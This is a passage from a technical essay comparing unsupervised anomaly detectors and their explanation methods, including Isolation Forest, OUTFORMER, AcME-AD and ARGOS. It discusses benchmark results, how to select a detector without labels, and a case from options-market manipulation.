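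Global anomalies lie where the data are sparse overall, and local ones where the data are sparse only compared with the surrounding region. Bouman and colleagues grouped the datasets by which detectors did well on them, so part of the contrast between the two groups follows from how they were formed. However, two datasets that earlier researchers had built to contain local and global anomalies each fell into the expected group.

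*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2024) compared 33 detectors and, unlike *ADBench*, found significant differences between them. These differences separate good detectors from poor ones but don't establish a single winner. In the 2023 version of the paper, a detector that uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour significantly outperformed the largest number of others. In the published version, the Extended Isolation Forest did.

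### Pretrained detectors

A newer kind of detector could make the first premise obsolete. In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called OUTFORMER on synthetic tables with labelled anomalies. Given a sample of normal rows from a new dataset, it can score other rows without further training or tuning.

OUTFORMER was compared with 11 other detectors on more than 1,500 datasets. It tied statistically for first place on ROC-AUC with kNN, the earlier method DTE-NP, and a detector based on TabPFN. It significantly outperformed all the others on the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the highest-scoring rows.

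Even so, OUTFORMER's average rank by ROC-AUC was 5.06 out of 12, so about four detectors did better on a typical dataset. It beat Isolation Forest on 55% of the datasets, tied on 7% and lost on 38%. On the *ADBench* datasets, where its lead was larger, it still lost to Isolation Forest on 18%. The first premise is therefore still well supported.

These results aren't directly comparable with those of Bouman and colleagues, whose detectors learned from data that included the anomalies. OUTFORMER and its competitors learned from normal rows only. Leaving the anomalies out of the training data should help kNN on a dataset like Musk, because they can't then be each other's neighbours. The best detector can therefore depend on whether the user has training data without anomalies.

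*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that researchers should compare detectors within application scenarios, because what counts as an anomaly varies so much between applications. If one detector consistently performed best in a given scenario, such as payment fraud, a good explainer for that detector would be enough for most users there. The benchmarks above mix applications, so their results can't rule out such a detector.

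### What a user loses with an Isolation Forest

On average, the Isolation Forest performs only slightly worse than the leading detectors. It was 0.009 behind the best detector in the comparison by Bouman and colleagues, and 0.015 behind WAND in Diop's. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, its average rank was 6.57, about one and a half places below the leaders.

The loss can be much larger on some datasets. On the 12 local datasets, the Isolation Forest's average was 0.133 below kNN's. Bouman and colleagues also compared every detector with the best one on each dataset, and many had a median of around 90% of the best ROC-AUC. That gap of about 10% overstates what users could gain in practice, because finding the best of 32 detectors requires labels, and the best detector on each dataset ranks first partly by chance.

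Users also have more choices than the second premise implies. LODA, ECOD and WAND explain their own scores, and PCA and the Extended Isolation Forest have model-specific explainers. Bouman and colleagues conclude that the Extended Isolation Forest and two versions of nearest-neighbour detection are enough for data like theirs. ExIFFI explains the Extended Isolation Forest. For the other two, the squared distance to a neighbour is a sum with one term per feature. If a row differs from its neighbour by 3 units of airflow and 1 of temperature, the squared distance is 10, and airflow accounts for 9 of it.

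The TabPFN-based detector has a similar advantage. It predicts each feature from the others and averages the errors, so each feature has its own error. Two of the four leading methods in the comparison by Ding and colleagues therefore come with per-feature evidence. However, none of the tests described so far covers these simple per-feature breakdowns, and a fault in one feature could raise the errors of others, as it does in PCA.

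The premise is strongest for detectors without such a breakdown. These include OUTFORMER, as well as any commercial product that returns only a score.

### Whether a black-box explanation is good enough

The paper that introduced AcME-AD doesn't test the method's main advantage, which is that it works on any detector. Zaccaria and colleagues explained only Isolation Forest. They chose it because it is popular, needs little compute and is generally accurate, but Local-DIFFI could already explain it. Later studies applied AcME-AD to LODA and EIF+, which also have their own explanation methods.

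Zaccaria and colleagues' experiment on the Satellite dataset was a good chance to test the argument, because the forest's recall was only 0.41. They could have tried several detectors, chosen the best and explained its alerts, but they used the forest only to measure speed and ranking quality. We therefore don't know whether a better detector with AcME-AD would have served users better than the forest with DIFFI.

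The evidence for PROTEUS is somewhat better, since Myrtakis and colleagues tested it on three detectors. For one of them, LODA, they also built a version of PROTEUS that selected features using LODA's own explanations. The standard version, which works with any detector, reproduced LODA's decisions on unseen rows almost as well. This suggests that a black-box method can sometimes match a model-specific one, at least for a global choice of features.

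A better detector doesn't guarantee a better system. Suppose detector A finds 80% of faults, and its own explanation identifies the right feature for 90% of those. Detector B finds 85%, but a black-box explainer identifies the right feature for only 75% of those. A gives a correct alert with a correct explanation for 72% of faults, and B for about 64%. B is still preferable if missing a fault is much worse than searching for its cause.

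The quality of the explanation can also depend on the detector. Takeishi and Kawahara's explainer did much worse on DAGMM than on the other detectors they tested, so users who choose a detector only for its detection performance may end up with one that is hard to explain. Testing this properly would require planting known faults in data, running several complete systems on it, and counting both the missed faults and the wrong explanations.

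### Choosing a detector without labels

The lack of labels is a serious problem for Zaccaria and colleagues' conclusion, because users can't keep the best-performing detector if they don't know which one it is. Ding and colleagues call choosing a detector and its settings without labelled anomalies "notoriously hard".

One way to choose a detector for a dataset without labels is to learn from past datasets that have them. A program records how detectors performed on the past datasets, learns to predict performance from information available without labels, and then predicts how each detector will perform on the new dataset. This works only if the new dataset resembles the past ones.

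OUTFORMER avoids the choice by using one pretrained model for everything, but it has a similar limitation. Ding and colleagues trained smaller models, each on one kind of synthetic data. A model trained on anomalies that break the usual dependence between features had a ROC-AUC of 0.994 on new tables of that kind, but only 0.748 on tables with clusters of normal rows and a different kind of anomaly. Mixing the kinds in training improves coverage, but the mixture may still not include the user's problem.

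A few labels may be enough to rule out a bad detector. With ten labelled anomalies and many normal rows, an estimated ROC-AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.08. That is small enough to reject kNN on Musk, but far too large to separate the Isolation Forest from detectors that are 0.01 better. Users with ten labelled anomalies should use them to eliminate detectors that fail, then choose among the rest on other grounds, such as the quality of their explanations.

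Users with no labels have to choose a detector by its average benchmark results. The leading detectors nearly tie on these, so it makes sense to prefer one with a well-tested explainer. This weakens the case for black-box explanation methods when there are no labels, which is when people most often use unsupervised detectors.

Black-box explainers can still help an analyst choose a detector. The analyst can run the same explainer on several detectors and show an expert which features each one relies on. Because the explainer is the same, differences in the feature rankings mostly reflect differences between the detectors.

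### ARGOS: selection in particle physics

Physicists have a partial solution for one case, the search for unknown particles in collision data. They don't know what the signal looks like, but they can often estimate what the data would look like without it. *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate in a measure called ARGOS.

It compares two sets of collision events. The first comes from the energy range under study and may contain a signal. The second, called the background template, imitates known physics in that range. If a share $p$ of the first set and a share $b$ of the template score above the detector's threshold, then

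$$\text{ARGOS} = \frac{p}{\sqrt b} - \sqrt b.$$

Neither share requires labels. To see why the measure works, suppose a fraction $f$ of the first set is signal, and a share $s$ of that signal scores above the threshold. If the template is perfect, $p = fs + (1-f)b$, so

$$\text{ARGOS} = f\Bigl(\frac{s}{\sqrt b} - \sqrt b\Bigr).$$

Physicists want to maximise the sensitivity, $s/\sqrt b$. The fraction $f$ is unknown but the same for every detector, so among detectors that pass the same share of background, the one with the highest ARGOS is also the most sensitive.

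For example, suppose two detectors each pass 1% of the template. The first passes 1.2% of the real events and the second 1.5%, so their ARGOS values are 0.02 and 0.05. If 1% of the events are signal, the first detector catches 21% of them and the second 51%. Users can rank the two detectors by ARGOS without knowing what fraction of the events are signal or how much of the signal each detector catches.

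Hein and colleagues tested ARGOS on simulated collisions with a known signal, comparing it with the usual practice of choosing the model with the lowest validation loss. This loss measures how well a model separates the two sets overall. Because nearly all events are background, it mostly reflects irrelevant differences between background events. As the number of signal events decreased, the sensitivity of one of their methods fell below 10 at 900 events when they selected models by loss, but only at around 600 when they selected by ARGOS. Selecting with the true labels worked best, as expected.

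Most users of tabular data have no equally good background template. If a factory's sample of normal operation comes from winter, ARGOS would give a detector a higher score in summer for flagging warm days. There must also be enough anomalies to produce a measurable excess of alerts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent and a detector flags six of them, along with 1% of the normal payments. It raises about 106 alerts instead of the expected 100, but that number varies by about 10 by chance.

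### Objections to black-box explainers

Carletti and colleagues reject the argument's emphasis on portability. They point out that people usually choose a type of model before thinking about explanations, so a method that works for every model is useful only because many models have no explainer of their own. They agree with Zaccaria and colleagues about the order of these steps, but their reasoning implies that Isolation Forest users should prefer DIFFI.

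They also raise three objections to the methods themselves. The first is that users may suspect that a black-box explanation is a crude approximation, since it ignores how the model works. But using a model's structure doesn't make an explanation faithful. Local-DIFFI uses the structure of the trees and still gives equal credit to every split on a path, whereas a black-box method at least responds to changes in the actual score.

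Carletti and colleagues add that when a simpler model imitates the detector, the need to check its fit is itself a reason for suspicion. Myrtakis and colleagues address this by estimating the fit on unseen data. Across 258 combinations of dataset, detector and feature-selection method, the squared differences between estimated and actual fit totaled 0.05. When they dropped one or both of their precautions against inflated estimates, the total rose to between 0.11 and 0.88. Users can therefore know roughly how far to trust the simpler model overall, but not for each alert.

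Their second objection, that altered inputs may be unlike any real data, is the most serious. The earlier examples showed that such inputs can make a faulty feature look harmless. Using similar background rows or Takeishi and Kawahara's value function can reduce the problem, but AcME-AD has no comparable protection. The objection also applies to some model-specific methods, including TreeSHAP with background data.

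Finally, Carletti and colleagues object that users must accept assumptions they may not understand, such as independence between features, and so must trust the explainer instead of the detector. DIFFI is easier to follow than Shapley values, but it also rests on assumptions, for example that important features tend to appear on short paths. Understanding a calculation also doesn't show that its result is right. The objection is more convincing for settings that can change the answer, such as KernelSHAP's background, which analysts should record with every explanation.

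### A case from options trading

In *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, Chen and Hybinette (2026) had a list of known anomalies, which most users of anomaly detectors lack. The list came from India's securities regulator, which alleges that a trading firm manipulated an index of bank shares on 18 days to profit from options. The regulator's order is interim, and the firm contests it.

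Chen and Hybinette trained seven detectors on 2022 data, set the alert thresholds using eight identified days in 2023, and tested on 2024, which had 209 trading days and the other ten identified days. The detectors used three features: the option's price, its implied volatility (how much movement the market expects), and how quickly its sensitivity to the index was changing.

| Detector | Identified days found | Days flagged | Precision |
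|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 of 10 | 41 | 24.4% |
| Autoencoder weighted by market conditions | 10 of 10 | 41 | 24.4% |
| One-class support vector machine | 9 of 10 | 42 | 21.4% |
| Autoencoder with attention | 9 of 10 | 47 | 19.2% |
| Isolation Forest | 8 of 10 | 31 | 25.8% |
| Isolation Forests by option type | 8 of 10 | 34 | 23.5% |
| Separate autoencoders for market conditions | 7 of 10 | 26 | 26.9% |

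A regulator who insisted on an Isolation Forest for the sake of its explainer would have missed two of the ten days, which seems to fit the situation that Zaccaria and colleagues describe. But the autoencoder also flagged ten more days than the forest, and the forest might have found the missing two with a lower threshold. The sample is also very small. If the two detectors were equally good, the two days on which they differed would both favour the same detector half the time.

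Chen and Hybinette's precision figures are probably too low, because they count every unlisted day as normal although the regulator had closely examined only the 30 most profitable days. They also report a single main run. In an earlier run with different settings, some detectors did better and some did worse.

They explained the autoencoder's alerts with exact Shapley values. Three features have only eight subsets, so they evaluated every subset, using 64 background rows. They did this for 64 rows from each of the 41 flagged days, or 2,624 rows. That takes at most about 1.3 million scores, a modest amount of computation for a small network.

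With more features, the cost rises quickly. Explaining one row exactly with 100 background rows takes the following number of scores:

| Features | Subsets | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 800 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 204,800 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 409,600 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 3.3 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million |

With up to 11 features, enumerating every subset takes no more computation than KernelSHAP's common setting of $2d + 2048$ subsets, so there is no reason to sample. For the ventilation unit's 12 readings, it takes about twice as much computation as that setting. Enumeration is still reasonable at 15 features for a fast detector and a few alerts a day, but it is rarely practical at 20.

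Even exact Shapley values depend on the background rows, and Chen and Hybinette used only one set of 64. They also didn't compare the Shapley values with the autoencoder's raw error on each feature, which would have taken no extra computation.

On average, price received 40.5% of the attribution, implied volatility 39.0% and the speed feature 20.5%. The unconfirmed alerts had almost the same mix as the identified days, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. Chen and Hybinette take this as consistent with some of the unconfirmed days being unrecorded manipulation. This is weak evidence because, with only three features, even an equal split would have a similarity of about 0.96 to the average mix. They acknowledge that extreme days in general might share this profile. Explaining some ordinary volatile days that raised no alert would help show whether the profile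 is related to manipulation.
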